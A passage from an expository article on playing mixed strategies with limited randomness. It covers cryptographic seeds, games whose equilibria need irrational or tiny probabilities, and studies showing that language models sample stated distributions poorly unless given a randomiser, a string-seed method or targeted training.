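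One-way functions are also necessary. Without them, for every efficient generator, some efficient program can guess the next bit correctly more than half the time, and a player could use that program to beat an opponent who relies on the generator. Hubáček and colleagues prove a similar result for every two-player zero-sum game in which neither player has a pure strategy that is always at least as good as its others. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent can gain an advantage over any player whose number of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The opponent learns enough about the player's random bits from past moves to predict one later move, and plays the best reply to it. The proof guarantees a gain in only one round, so the average gain per round could be very small. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether an efficient opponent could always win a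 fixed amount per round.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. In practice, software relies on ciphers that cryptographers have tried and failed to break. An agent can ask its operating system for a secret seed of 256 random bits and stretch it with such a cipher into enough moves for a million rounds of matching pennies. An opponent with unlimited computing power could win at least 999,744 of those rounds, but a real opponent would have to search about 10⁷⁷ seeds or find a flaw in the cipher. A shortage of random bits therefore doesn't prevent most software agents from playing mixed strategies repeatedly.

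The agent does need a cryptographically secure generator. Python's random module uses the Mersenne Twister by default, which is suitable for simulations but not for play against a determined opponent. If an agent uses one output bit per move, an opponent who has seen about 20,000 moves can solve a system of linear equations for the generator's internal state and predict every later move.

An even shorter seed can be enough against weaker opponents. Under a stronger assumption about hard problems, Budinich and Fortnow show that a number of bits proportional to log n can protect a player if the opponent's computing time stays below a fixed limit and the player can compute for longer than that. The number of possible seeds is only about a fixed power of n, so an opponent with enough time could try them all.

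*Algorithms for Playing Games with Limited Randomness* (Kalyanaraman and Umans, 2007) gives a strategy that uses similarly few bits without assuming anything about the opponent's computing power. In a zero-sum game with k actions and T rounds, the player needs a number of bits proportional to log k + log log T + log(1/ε). With high probability, its average payoff comes close to that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The theorem is stated for opponents that adapt during play, but the proof treats the opponent's strategies as fixed while averaging over the player's random bits. The guarantee can't hold against an opponent with unlimited computing power that reacts to the moves it sees, because Budinich and Fortnow's predictor would win nearly every round of a long game of matching pennies. It holds if the opponent's play doesn't depend on the outcomes of the player's random draws.

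### When the seed leaks or is shared

An opponent that has the seed can predict all of the player's moves and win every round of matching pennies, even if those moves pass every statistical test for randomness. In Valizadeh and Gohari's terms, the conditional entropy has fallen to zero.

A partial leak can be almost as bad. If an opponent learns all but 40 of the 256 bits, about a trillion seeds remain, few enough for ordinary hardware to search. Each round of matching pennies eliminates about half of the wrong seeds, so after about 50 rounds the opponent will almost certainly have found the right one. Guessable seeds have the same weakness. An agent that uses the time of day in seconds has only 86,400 possible seeds, and an opponent needs about 20 rounds to find the right one. The agent can recover by switching to a new secret seed, as long as it keeps the new seed out of everything the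 opponent can read, including any reasoning that a language model writes down.

Sharing a seed between copies of an agent causes problems even if no opponent learns the seed. Nash equilibrium requires the players to draw their moves independently of each other. If two copies of the same program play matching pennies with the same seed, they show the same side every time and Row wins every round. An opponent can also watch one copy's game and use its moves to predict and beat another copy that is a few rounds behind. A developer can prevent both problems by giving each copy its own secret seed.

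## In which games does rounding the probabilities fail?

When two players each move once, both can round their equilibrium probabilities to a few digits and still have almost no regret. Rounding is less reliable in games with more players or no fixed end. With three players, there may be no exact equilibrium at any finite capability, and players with almost no regret may play strategies that are far from any equilibrium. In some games with no fixed end, rounding one probability to zero turns an almost certain win into a certain loss.

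### Irrational probabilities

Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, give a small game in which all three players need irrational probabilities. Each player chooses A or B, and each cell gives the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| | 2 plays A, 3 plays A | 2 plays B, 3 plays A | 2 plays A, 3 plays B | 2 plays B, 3 plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 plays A | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
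| 1 plays B | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

Let a, b and c be the probabilities that players 1, 2 and 3 play A. Their expected payoffs are as follows.

- Player 1 earns b(1 − c) from A and 1 − b from B.
- Player 2 earns (1 − a)(1 − c) from A and c from B.
- Player 3 earns 2ab from A and 1 − ab from B.

Each player must be indifferent between its two actions. Player 1's condition gives b = 1/(2 − c), and player 3's gives ab = 1/3, so a = (2 − c)/3. Player 2's condition then becomes c² + 3c − 1 = 0, so c = (√13 − 3)/2, or about 0.303. This makes a about 0.566 and b about 0.589. Orzech and Rinard show that no player can use a pure strategy in equilibrium, so this is the only equilibrium. All three probabilities are irrational, so all three players need infinite C, and the bounded-randomness version of the game has no equilibrium, however large the players' capabilities are.

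The square root arises because the conditions multiply two players' probabilities. In a two-player game, each condition contains only one player's probabilities, so the equations are linear and have rational solutions.

Nash's poker game has the same property. The second player opens on a high card with probability 0.826 and bluffs on a low one with probability 0.044. If the other two players pass, the third bluffs with probability 0.635. The exact values of all three probabilities involve √321.

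Even games with very simple rules can require irrational probabilities. *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019) gives a three-player example whose payoffs are all 0 or 1. *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) gives another example, in which a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many of the others choose each action.

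Square roots are always enough for some equilibrium when three players have two actions each and whole-number payoffs. With four players they may not be. In Orzech and Rinard's four-player game, player 1's probability is about 0.529, and it solves

7z⁶ − 42z⁵ + 89z⁴ − 83z³ + 40z² − 10z + 1 = 0

No formula using only arithmetic and roots of any order can express this number, so the player would have to store the equation itself.

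Rounding still works well if the players only want low regret. In the three-player game, rounding to 0.57, 0.59 and 0.30 leaves no player with a regret above 0.007, in a game where payoffs go up to 2. A player can also draw from the exact distribution with few random bits. Player 3's probability of choosing A begins 0.0100110 in binary. The player flips a coin for each digit, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and stops at the first flip that differs from its digit. The player chooses A if that flip is 0 and B if it is 1. Each flip has a 1/2 chance of ending the draw, so the player needs two flips on average.

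### Low regret far from any equilibrium

*On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) distinguishes between strategies that are almost in equilibrium, meaning every player has low regret, and strategies that are near an equilibrium, meaning every probability is close to its value in some exact equilibrium. Strategies close enough to an equilibrium always have low regret, but strategies with low regret aren't always close to an equilibrium.

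Suppose a player earns 1 from Left and 0.999 from Right, whatever the others do. In equilibrium it always plays Left. If it always plays Right instead, its regret is only 0.001, but its behaviour is as far from equilibrium as possible.

In two-player games, a stricter limit on regret solves this problem. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that for any two-player game and any desired closeness, some ε is small enough that every ε-equilibrium is that close to an exact one. The number of digits in this ε grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the number of digits of closeness required. In the example, any ε well below 0.001 forces the player to choose Left most of the time.

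With more players, the required ε can be far smaller. Etessami and Yannakakis build games whose equilibrium conditions encode a calculation by forcing some probabilities to equal the product of others. Starting from 1/2 and squaring m times gives t = 1/2^(2^m), which is about 6 × 10^−309 for m = 10. The game's size grows only polynomially with m. In its only equilibrium, player 1 chooses its first action with probability proportional to t and its second with twice that probability.

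A fourth player earns 1 for naming the action that player 1 chooses. In equilibrium, player 4 always names the second action, because player 1 is twice as likely to choose it as the first. But both actions are so unlikely that player 4 would lose less than t by always naming the first instead. The players would then be at a t-equilibrium in which player 4 does the opposite of what it does in the exact equilibrium. If player 1 stores its probabilities with 64 binary digits, the probabilities of both actions round to zero, and player 4 has no reason to prefer either one.

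Payoffs can be just as hard to predict. If a fifth player earns 1 whenever player 4 names the second action, it earns 1 in the exact equilibrium and 0 in the approximate one. In general, low regret shows only that no player can gain much by changing its strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, it also keeps payoffs close to their equilibrium values. A player with regret ε earns at most ε less than its equilibrium payoff, and if its opponent also has regret ε, it earns at most ε more. To predict behaviour, an approximation must be close to the equilibrium itself.

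Probabilities close to those of an equilibrium can be much harder to compute. Etessami and Yannakakis also build games in which player 1's two probabilities are proportional to a sum of square roots, √d₁ + √d₂ + …, and to a whole number k. Player 4 names whichever is larger, so predicting its move requires deciding whether the sum exceeds k. When Etessami and Yannakakis wrote, researchers had been trying since the 1970s, without success, to find out whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always do this. Knowing which actions the players use doesn't help, although in a two-player game it would make an equilibrium easy to compute.

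### The hide-or-run game

So far, players who round an exact equilibrium have kept their regret low. This changes if a game can go on forever. de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, describe a game in which player 1 hides behind a hill and wants to get home, while player 2 waits with a single snowball. In each round, both choose at the same time:

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 throws |
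|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hides | Play another round | Player 1 is safe |
| Player 1 runs | Player 1 gets home | Player 1 is hit |

Player 1 wins if it gets home, which it can always do once player 2 has thrown and missed. Suppose player 1 runs with probability ε in each round. Player 2 wins only if it throws in the same round that player 1 runs. If player 2 throws in the first round, it wins with probability ε. Waiting lowers its chance, because player 1 may get home first. If player 2 never throws, player 1 eventually runs and gets home, after 1/ε rounds on average. So player 1 wins with probability at least 1 − ε.

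Player 1 can't guarantee a win with probability 1. If player 1 ever runs with positive probability, player 2 may throw in that round, and if player 1 never runs, player 2 can wait forever. The game therefore has no exact equilibrium, even with unlimited precision. Nash's theorem doesn't apply because the game has no last round, so each player has infinitely many pure strategies. The game still has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε.

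If player 1 aims for ε = 0.001 but its sampler rounds probabilities to the nearest multiple of 1/256, ε becomes zero and player 1 never runs. Player 2 then waits forever, and player 1's chance of winning falls from 99.9% to zero. A language model that never picks an unlikely option would lose the same way. The bound on rounding errors from single-move games does not limit the loss here, because a difference of 0.001 per round adds up over thousands of rounds.

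The player can easily avoid this loss if it knows the limits of its randomness. If it runs with probability 1/256 instead of rounding to zero, it wins at least 99.6% of the time. The player needs to keep the rare action possible, but the exact probability matters little.

### Seven terraces of Purgatory

Linking several of these games makes the required probabilities much smaller. *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, by Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen, presents its example as a riddle. Dante must climb the seven terraces of Purgatory to reach Paradise. Each day, Lucifer hides a penny with heads or tails up, and Dante guesses which. If he is right, he climbs one terrace. If he wrongly guesses heads, he returns to the first terrace. If he wrongly guesses tails, he loses forever.

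Guessing tails is like running and guessing heads is like hiding. With two terraces, Dante can win with probability 3/4 by guessing tails 1/16 of the time on the first and 1/5 of the time on the second. Suppose Lucifer shows heads on the first terrace and tails on the second. On each attempt, Dante loses with probability 1/16 and reaches Paradise with probability 15/16 × 1/5 = 3/16. Otherwise he starts again, so he wins three times as often as he loses. If Lucifer shows heads on both terraces, Dante also wins with probability 15/16 × 4/5 = 3/4. Any other choice by Lucifer gives Dante at least as good a chance.

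Dante takes a smaller risk on the first terrace because he may have to repeat it many times. Suppose Lucifer shows heads up to some terrace and tails on all the higher ones. Dante then reaches Paradise only if he guesses tails on every higher terrace in a single attempt. His risk on the lower terrace must be small compared with the product of his probabilities of guessing tails on the higher ones, so each added terrace roughly squares the smallest probability.

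The table shows a strategy that wins on all seven terraces with probability at least 3/4. It also shows the largest probabilities that any strategy with this guarantee can use if it depends only on the current terrace.

| Terrace | Chance of guessing tails | Largest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1/17 | 1/12 |
| 5 | 1/257 | 1/144 |
| 4 | 1/65,537 | 1/20,736 |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10^−10 | 2.3 × 10^−9 |
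| 2 | 5.4 × 10^−20 | 5.4 × 10^−18 |
| 1 | 2.9 × 10^−39 | 2.9 × 10^−35 |

In general, winning on n terraces with probability at least 1 − ε, for any ε below 1/2, takes a patience (the inverse of the smallest positive probability) of at least

((1 − ε)/ε²)^(2^(n−2))

This bound is doubly exponential, because its exponent is exponential in n. Hansen and colleagues show that accepting a lower chance of winning helps little. With 20 terraces, even a 1/4 chance of winning requires a patience of at least 2^65,536. Adapting to Lucifer's past moves doesn't avoid the tiny probabilities either.

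If Dante stores his probabilities with 64 binary digits, his chance of guessing tails on the first terrace rounds to zero. Lucifer can then show tails there every day, and Dante never leaves. As in the hide-or-run game, he can do better by choosing a strategy his sampler can represent. If he aims to win with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4, his smallest probability is 2^−64, which fits in 64 digits.

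Hansen and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that writes out near-optimal strategies as fractions or lists needs exponential memory in the worst case. Drawing moves from such a strategy can take much less memory. To guess tails with probability 2^−128, Dante can flip a coin up to 128 times and guess tails only if every flip comes up heads. This takes a counter that goes up to 128, and two flips on average, because he can stop at the first tails. With 30 terraces, a strategy that wins at least half the time uses a probability of 2^(−2^30) on the first terrace. A 31-bit counter is enough to draw a move with that probability, although writing the probability out takes about a billion binary digits.

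The greater obstacle is how long the game can last. Hansen and colleagues calculate that if Dante uses any strategy with a 3/4 chance of winning, Lucifer can keep him in Purgatory for roughly 10²⁵ years on average. Over any realistic period, an observer could not distinguish such a strategy from one that never guesses tails on the first terrace.

### Does the opponent need such small probabilities too?

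Lucifer needs no randomness, because Dante can win with probability as close to 1 as he likes. No strategy guarantees Lucifer anything, so all of them are equally good by this standard. Dante needs doubly exponential patience while Lucifer needs a patience of only 1, an even larger gap than in Orzech and Rinard's imitation games.

The gap depends on the rules. In *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Safety Games*, Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2017) prove that both players can need doubly exponential patience in the same game. Their example is the Purgatory Duel, described in the longer version, *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*. Before each attempt, a fair coin decides which player climbs and which hides the penny. The climber wins by reaching the top and loses by making the fatal kind of wrong guess. If neither ever happens,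 player 2 wins. Each player climbs about half the time, so each needs tiny probabilities.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that near-optimal play can require patience exponential in the number of actions, even in a game with only one state from which play continues. In a zero-sum game with a single move, by contrast, Lipton and Young's short lists need only logarithmic patience.

### How common are these games?

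Worst-case theorems don't show how often such games occur, but their conditions give some indication. Irrational probabilities are probably common in games where three or more players all mix, because the equilibrium equations usually contain products of probabilities. Rounding these probabilities does little harm because regret stays low. Games in which a large change in behaviour produces only a tiny regret are more contrived, with long chains of multiplications built into their payoffs.

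The extreme patience in Purgatory depends on simultaneous moves and unlimited time. If the players of such a game take turns and see each other's moves, pure strategies are enough. A deadline also makes rounding much less harmful. If player 1 in the hide-or-run game must get home within T rounds, it can win with probability T/(T + 1). To do this, it runs with probability 1/(T + 1) in the first round and raises that probability as the deadline approaches. With 100 rounds, it wins 99% of the time. If it rounds every probability to the nearest sixteenth, it doesn't start running until 30 rounds remain, but it still wins at least 94% of the time. Without the deadline, the same rounding could reduce its chance of winning to zero.

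Discounting has a similar effect. If each round of delay makes winning worth 1% less, the hide-or-run game has an exact equilibrium in which, each round, player 1 runs with probability 1/11 and player 2 throws with probability 1/11. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* reports that exponential patience is enough for near-optimal play in discounted games, so the probabilities take only polynomially many digits to write. The same is true of ε-equilibria in games where each player's only goal is to avoid certain bad states.

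Most real interactions have a deadline or involve players who prefer to win sooner. The hide-or-run game better fits an intruder who can wait indefinitely to make one attempt against a guard who can search only once. The Purgatory game also requires a series of stages, a return to the start after most failures, and one kind of mistake that ends the game. If Dante has only a week, he must guess correctly every day, and his best strategy is to flip a fair coin on each terrace, which wins with probability 1/128.

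## Can a language model draw from a distribution it is given?

Language models often fail to carry out a mixed strategy, even when they are given one. Researchers can test this step separately from choosing a strategy by stating the distribution in the prompt.

In a study published in November 2026, Foster asked six recent models to choose between two letters, one with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π. Foster tested nine values of π, from 1/100 to 99/100, and started a new conversation for every answer. Three of the models are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), and three have openly available weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning).

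When the models reasoned before answering and had no source of random numbers, they picked the likelier letter in all but 52 of the 14,400 answers where the probabilities were unequal. Their choice frequencies missed the targets by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average. A player that always picks the likelier letter misses by 15.4 points on average, even if it splits its choices equally when π = 1/2. When π = 1/100, such a player misses by only one point, but never taking a rare action can still greatly reduce its payoff, as in the hide-or-run game.

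Reasoning can make the problem worse. Qwen3.8's average error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had found the same pattern in eight older models. They asked each model to answer 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At p = 45%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1 in only 2 of 100 calls. As p passed 50%, it switched from almost always answering 0 to almost always answering 1. Raising the temperature to 2, the highest setting allowed, made almost no difference. A small change in p even outweighed the model's bias toward certain words. Asked to choose "sun" and "moon" with equal probability, Gemini chose "sun" 98% of the time, but it never did when asked to choose "sun" with a probability of 49%.

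### Finding the right mix and not playing it

In other prompts, Yang and Zhang left the model to work out the probability. One prompt describes a version of matching pennies in which the model wins by matching its opponent. The model wins or loses $1.50 if it plays heads and $1 if it plays tails. The opponent is indifferent between heads and tails only when the model plays heads with probability 2/5.

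Yang and Zhang tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, all from 2025. They report that the models could derive the correct mix but did not follow it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again switched at 50%, so if the correct probability of heads were 2/5, they would play tails nearly every time. An opponent who always played heads would then win $1 a game instead of breaking even. The other three models followed neither the correct mix nor a simple switch.

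A genetics problem more clearly separates working out a distribution from drawing from it, because there is no opponent. A fragment of genetic code fits genes A and B equally well, and earlier fragments have matched A 1,000 times and B 1,500 times. To keep these proportions, the model should assign the fragment to A with probability 40%. All five models worked out this probability, but they almost never answered A.

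A change of wording can also disrupt the first step. Yang and Zhang turned the matching game into a story about a startup that chooses between a luxury and an affordable product while a large rival tries to match its choice. The models were then much less likely to look for a mix. In one typical answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the less profitable option because it expected the rival to block the more profitable one.

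### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, examined the probabilities inside language models. They mainly studied GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and called it 200 times per prompt at a temperature of 1.

GPT-4o answered A all 200 times when prompted to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. When the probabilities were swapped, it answered B all 200 times. It evidently used the instruction only to pick the more likely answer.

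For the 70/30 prompt, the scores of the two answers differed by 14.75 before sampling, which gives odds of about 2.5 million to 1 at a temperature of 1. The sampler divides the scores by the temperature, so odds of 7 to 3 would require a temperature of 14.75 / ln(7/3), or about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, which still gives odds of about 1,600 to 1. A target with five unequal options would require a temperature of at least 56. For an equal split between two options, the scores differed by 9.21, and no finite temperature makes answers with unequal scores equally likely.

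Very high temperatures also make irrelevant tokens more likely. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, raised the temperature as high as 10. The models' answers still failed statistical tests against the target distribution, and many were unreadable.

A model could instead think of a number u between 0 and 1 and answer A if u is below 0.7. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to do this. It applied the rule correctly every time, but its 200 values of u all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. The model can't produce the random number that the method needs. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

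### Training for a single best answer

Developers first train a language model to continue text, which produces a base model, and then train it to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues measured how this later training affects sampling in OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published each stage. The table gives the average total variation distance from five target distributions.

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance |
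|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferred answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

More training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5's base model had an average distance of 0.203. A version with extra training on code did slightly better, at 0.168, while the version trained to follow instructions did much worse, at 0.540.

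The prompts for the base models included three worked examples and those for the instruction-trained models included none, which could explain part of the difference. Jang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with identical prompts. They added varying amounts of the weight change from Qwen2.5's instruction training to the base model. The distance was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. These models are small and date from 2024, but Gu and colleagues saw a similar contrast in the later OLMo 3. Its base model gave each digit from 0 to 9 a probability between 6% and 14%, while the post-trained version gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%.

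Jang and colleagues suggest that rewards for single answers cause the problem. Suppose the rewarded answer is A 70% of the time and B the other 30%. A model that always answers A earns the reward 70% of the time, but one that mixes 70/30 earns it only 58% of the time. Training that scores each answer separately therefore favours the model that never mixes.

### Describing a distribution is easier

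GPT-4o could describe distributions that it couldn't draw from. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time. Some gave examples or told the model about its bias, but the best of the eight still had an average distance of 0.43. Two other prompts asked for the whole distribution, either as a list of 20 draws or as a set of probabilities, and both had an average distance of 0.03.

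This comparison overstates the model's knowledge, because the prompt already contained the target distribution. For the second kind of description, ordinary software also did the sampling. A test on 100 survey questions is more informative because the model had to estimate the distribution itself. Its descriptions had an average distance of 0.22 from the real survey results, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers it gave as 100 imagined respondents.

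When asked for a list, GPT-4o wrote the entries in almost the same order every time. If a player used those entries as its moves, an opponent who had seen one list could predict most of the next.

### Do newer models draw better?

Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five newer or larger models. A player that always gives one of the most likely answers would have an average distance of 0.54 from the study's five target distributions.

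| Model | Favourite number from 1 to 100 | Share of answers | Average distance from the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o but was still far from reliable. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. With 1,000 separate calls per distribution, ten of the models passed none of the statistical tests. Tests with that many calls can detect small errors, so failing one doesn't by itself show that a model is easy to exploit.

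Gu and colleagues measured exploitability more directly. They told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows how often the model inspects each server attacks the one it inspects least. This attack would succeed 75% of the time if the model inspected all four equally often, but it would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither the larger model nor the newer one did better than Gemini 3 Flash.

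The models Foster tested are newer still, but Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash are their makers' cheaper lines, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

### Past moves fix the frequencies but create patterns

Foster also had each model make ten decisions in a row while seeing its earlier choices. When the two letters were assigned equal probabilities, five of the six models chose each letter about half the time. But they did this by switching letters 80 to 99% of the time, so an opponent who always bet on a switch would be right just as often.

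Some models also gave each letter a fixed quota per sequence. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce an even split in only about 12 of 48. With π = 1/3, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. An opponent who knows the quota and has seen nine moves can predict the tenth. With unequal probabilities, the three commercial models and Nemotron kept choosing the likelier letter almost every time, even when they could see their past choices.

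Yang and Zhang found similar corrections within a single answer. When they asked for two draws with p just below 50%, the models usually gave 0 first and then 1. When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all the digits it had drawn so far, its overall frequencies were close to uniform, but it tended to avoid digits it had just used.

### Supplying the random number

Access to a randomiser largely solves the problem. The six models Foster tested could call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and they had to decide how to use it. All six used it in nearly every decision. The table gives their average errors in percentage points. Even perfect sampling would show some error, because each model made a limited number of choices.

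| Model | Reasoning, no tool | Reasoning with the randomiser | Expected from perfect sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The models can therefore turn a given random number into the right choice. Gu and colleagues reached the same conclusion by putting random numbers in the prompt. They also found that strong models can carry out a simple pseudorandom generator step by step in their reasoning if the prompt supplies its code and a seed. This takes many tokens per draw, and someone has to store the generator's state between calls.

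### Making a random number from a string

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, describe a prompt that needs no tool. It tells the model to write a random string and then use the whole string to make its choice. The model usually works out the arithmetic itself. To play Left with probability 1/8, for example, it could proceed as follows:

1. Write a string, such as q7Zk.
2. Add the characters' standard numerical codes: 113 + 55 + 90 + 107 = 365.
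3. Divide by 8 and keep the remainder, which is 5.
4. Play Left if the remainder is 0 and Right otherwise.

Models sometimes instead use a rolling hash, which multiplies each character's code by a different power of a fixed number before adding the results, so the hash also depends on the order of the characters.

The method works because the sampler makes a random draw for every token of the string, and the sum combines these draws. Suppose there are M possible remainders and n characters, and each character's own remainder has a total variation distance of d from uniform. Misaki and Akiba prove that the final remainder's distance from uniform is at most

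(√(M − 1) / 2) × (2d)^n

For a fair coin, M is 2. If each character's code is even 75% of the time, d is 0.25, and a choice based on one character would be badly biased. With ten characters, the distance from a fair coin is at most 0.0005.

This bound assumes that the characters are independent, that M is prime and that the model makes no arithmetic mistakes. It also isn't useful if d is 1/2 or more. Misaki and Akiba extend the result to other values of M, but independence is a strong assumption for a language model, which chooses each token based on the previous ones.

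A second theorem allows the characters to depend on each other. It requires that every possible character keep some minimum probability at every position, and that the rule for turning strings into numbers be chosen at random. Top-k or top-p sampling can violate the first condition by setting some characters' probabilities to zero, in which case the theorem does not apply.

The method worked well in experiments despite these gaps. Misaki and Akiba tested five models on several tasks, with ten sets of 100 draws each. The table shows the average total variation distance for a coin with probabilities 30% and 70%, and for a choice among nine options, one with probability 36% and the others with 8% each.

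| Model | Coin, ordinary prompt | Coin, with string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Pseudorandom generator | | 0.040 | | 0.128 |

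QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of reasoning, came close to matching the pseudorandom generator. Longer strings do not always reduce the distance, although the bound suggests they should. On the nine-option task, DeepSeek-R1's distance fell from 0.446 with 8 characters to 0.141 with about 26, then rose to 0.264 with about 142. Misaki and Akiba attribute the rise to arithmetic mistakes.

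They also tested the method in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to find patterns in an opponent's play. Each match had 100 games, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The programs saw all past moves, while the model saw none. With the string method, the model's average score was close to zero. It did worse when prompted only to play the equilibrium mix, and it lost consistently when allowed to choose freely.

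This test is weaker than it seems. The model saw no history, so each move was a separate draw from the same distribution, and the programs could exploit only how often it played each move. The match was also too short to reveal a small advantage reliably. Over 100 games, the score has a standard deviation of about 8 points even with perfectly random play, which could easily hide an advantage of 0.05 points per game, or 5 points in total.

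### Can an opponent with the same model predict the string?

At a temperature of zero, an opponent with the same model and prompt can predict a player's move by running the model. Small differences in how computers round numbers may occasionally change the result, but a player shouldn't rely on them to keep its move secret.

Misaki and Akiba generated strings at temperature zero, each time showing the model its earlier strings and asking for a new one. The strings became harder to compress as the model reasoned for longer. A string that is hard to compress has few simple patterns, but an opponent with the same model and the earlier strings could still reproduce the next one.

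At a positive temperature, the string also depends on the sampler's random numbers. An opponent who doesn't have those numbers can't know which string the model will write, but can run the same model thousands of times to learn how often it makes each move. The opponent can then exploit any remaining bias.

QwQ-32B's answers show how such a bias can arise. In a test with a fair coin, 947 of its 1,000 strings began with the digit 7. In 50 answers, the model chose heads or tails using only the first character. That character was 7 in 45 of them, which gave 43 tails and 2 heads. If all its other answers were fair, an opponent who always bet on tails would win about 0.04 pennies per round of matching pennies. The loss is small, but an ordinary set of 100 draws would probably not reveal it.

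As with a seed, the opponent must not see the string or the rest of the model's reasoning until both players have moved.

### Training models to sample

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 open models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to draw numbers from stated distributions. They compared training a model on many random draws from the target distribution with training it on the exact probability of each possible next token.

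Suppose the model should output 12 with probability 0.2, 15 with probability 0.3 and 40 with probability 0.5, and each digit is a token. The first digit should be 1 or 4 with equal probability. After a 1, the next should be 2 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6. This second method rewards the model for matching these probabilities, while the usual training rewards it for giving one good answer.

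Both methods typically reduced the sampling error by a factor of two to four on kinds of distribution that were not in the training data. These included a choice among six options with stated probabilities, the same task as playing a given mixed strategy. The trained models also did better than the same models using the string method, which Baldelli and colleagues found to be unreliable, with performance that varied between models.

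The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. Baldelli and colleagues asked the models to write multiple-choice questions that placed the correct answer in each of four positions equally often. The first method brought GPT-OSS-20B closer to an equal split, reducing its distance from 0.166 to 0.072, but moved Llama 3.2 3B further away, from 0.066 to 0.189. Many models also became worse at arithmetic problems, perhaps because the training rewarded short answers without reasoning.

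An error two to four times smaller can still be large enough to exploit. Baldelli and colleagues note that when the distribution is written down, a pseudorandom generator is exact and takes less compute. They recommend their training for requests such as "tell me a random city", where nobody has listed the options or their probabilities.

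## Do AI agents play the equilibrium mix in games?

Recent language models can closely follow a distribution stated in the prompt if they have an outside source of random numbers. But in a game, an agent usually has to work out the right distribution from the payoffs. Programs built for one game do most of this work before play begins, while a general-purpose language model has to do it during play.

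### How poker programs store a mixed strategy

A poker program needs a probability distribution over actions for every information set, a group of positions the player can't tell apart because they differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. In one set, the program might fold 10% of the time, call 60% and raise 30%. It stores these probabilities in a table, looks them up when the position arises, and uses a random number generator to choose an action. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, described this as the leading approach in 2015.

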